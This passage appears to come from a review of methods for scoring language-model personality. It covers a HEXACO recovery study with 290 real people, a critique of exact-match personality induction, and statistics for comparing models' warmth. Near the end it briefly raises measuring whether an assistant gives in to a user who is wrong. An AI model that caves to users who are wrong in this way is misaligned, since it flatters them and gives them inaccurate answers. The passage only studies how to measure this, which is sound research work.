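Wigler and colleagues ran a much more demanding version with the profiles of 290 real people. Each person had completed the HEXACO-60, a questionnaire that measures honesty-humility as well as five traits similar to the Big Five. The procedure had three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 turned a person's answers, together with some biographical facts and a description of their appearance, into a personality description of about 1,000 words.
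2. GPT-4.1 played this person in a life-story interview with 24 questions.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which saw only the interview, filled in the 60 questionnaire items as it thought the person would.

The recovered scores correlated with the real ones at 0.75 on average, ranging from 0.68 for conscientiousness to 0.83 for extraversion. Other generators and scorers did nearly as well. For comparison, when people take a HEXACO questionnaire twice, about two weeks apart, their scores correlate at about 0.89. In a separate test, two models picked the personality description behind an interview from five candidates, all stripped of biographical details. Both were right about 79% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

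This is strong evidence that current models can put detailed personality information into text and that other models can extract it. The extracting models may not do as well with ordinary writing, because the description in step 1 was based on every answer in the questionnaire and the interview was designed to bring personality out. Wigler and colleagues cite studies of text by real people that found correlations between 0.37 and 0.53, but they warn against a direct comparison.

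They also compared the generated interviews with recorded conversations by 248 of the same people. Language models rated both kinds of text for ten features, such as warmth and vulnerability. Nine features correlated significantly between the two, but only at 0.13 to 0.27. The conversations lasted three minutes and the interviews ran to about 8,000 words, so a strong correlation was hardly possible. Still, a score from one kind of text only weakly predicts the same person's score in another.

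The results for models without an assigned profile are the most relevant to scoring ordinary assistants. Three of these models shared a default personality near the ends of the five-point scale, with about 5.0 for honesty-humility and conscientiousness and 1.0 to 1.3 for emotionality. The personality in their life stories was somewhat closer to human averages, but still far from them. A scale can't rank assistants if they all score near its maximum. Two scorers from different companies also had almost identical patterns of bias (a correlation of 0.994), so their scores can agree and both be wrong.

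### What an exact match on five traits means

Rajput, Song and colleagues criticise studies that report success on one trait at a time in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026). They fine-tuned five older models on the Essays dataset, in which each of the Big Five traits is either high or low, giving 32 possible profiles. Each tuned model wrote an essay and then answered a Big Five questionnaire, and the result counted as correct only if all five traits matched the target.

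The best models matched 3 of the 32 profiles, or 9.38%, compared with 3.12% by chance. One of them was Gemma-7B without fine-tuning. Random guessing would match at least three profiles in about 8% of attempts, and Rajput and colleagues tested dozens of configurations, so luck alone should produce a few results this high.

An exact match is also a severe standard. If the accuracy on each trait is p and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all five right is

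p⁵

An accuracy of 62% per trait gives about a 9% chance that all five labels are correct, 80% gives 33%, and 94% gives 73%. The low figure is therefore compatible with moderate success on single traits. A complete profile of a subject model will probably have at least one wrong label unless the scorer is very accurate.

The experiment is less informative about text classifiers than the other recovery studies are, because it scored the models' questionnaire answers and not the essays. The published questionnaire prompts also specify which traits the model should portray. Other studies found such instructions highly effective on questionnaires, so the near-chance result may have as much to do with the set-up as with personality. Fine-tuning reduced the variability of the answers by roughly 15% to 33% but did not make them more accurate.

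### Comparing models without measuring a human trait

Many uses of a scorer don't require the claim that it measures a disposition. A developer may only want to know whether the new version of an assistant writes colder replies than the old one, or which of five models most often encourages risky choices. For these uses, the score only has to detect differences in the replies. Lin likewise recommends cautious names for what a scorer measures. For example, "share of replies that readers would call warm" is far easier to defend than "agreeableness".

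This is a good defence, and it removes the need to show that a language model has anything like a human personality, but the scores still need validation. Lin notes that researchers comparing models may first have to establish measurement invariance, which here means that equally warm replies get the same score on average whichever model wrote them. Otherwise a difference in style can change the scorer's error rates and look like a difference in warmth.

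Hand-labelled samples from each model can show whether a difference in scores for a trait such as warmth comes from style, provided the labellers don't know which model wrote a reply. Researchers can also rewrite one model's replies in the style of another and have people confirm that the replies are still as warm. If model A scores 0.20 higher than model B, and rewriting A's replies in B's style lowers its score by 0.15, most of the difference is probably due to style.

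To detect change, a team also needs to know how much the score varies when the model has not changed. It can score the same version several times, with new samples of prompts and new runs, and compare the difference between two versions with this variation. It can also introduce a known change, such as an instruction to be slightly more curt, and check whether the score starts to shift at about the point where people start to notice the change.

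The statistics have to allow for the fact that replies to the same prompt resemble one another. Lin warns against treating such replies as independent. If there are m replies per prompt and their scores have an intraclass correlation of ρ (the share of the variation that comes from differences between prompts), the effective number of replies is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 50 prompts, 20 replies to each and a ρ of 0.3, the 1,000 replies carry about as much information as 149 independent ones (1,000 / 6.7). A difference between two models that looks highly significant if the 1,000 replies are treated as independent may not be significant with 149. Using the same prompts for both models and comparing the scores prompt by prompt recovers some of the lost precision.

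Even a well-validated ranking applies only to the kind of prompts it came from. A developer who wants to use the warmth score to predict whether an assistant will give in to a user who is wrong is again making a claim about conduct. To test it, the developer would have to write down the expected relationship, measure both warmth and giving in on models not used to develop the scorer, and check whether the score predicts better than a simpler measure, such as how often each model agrees with the user's first message.
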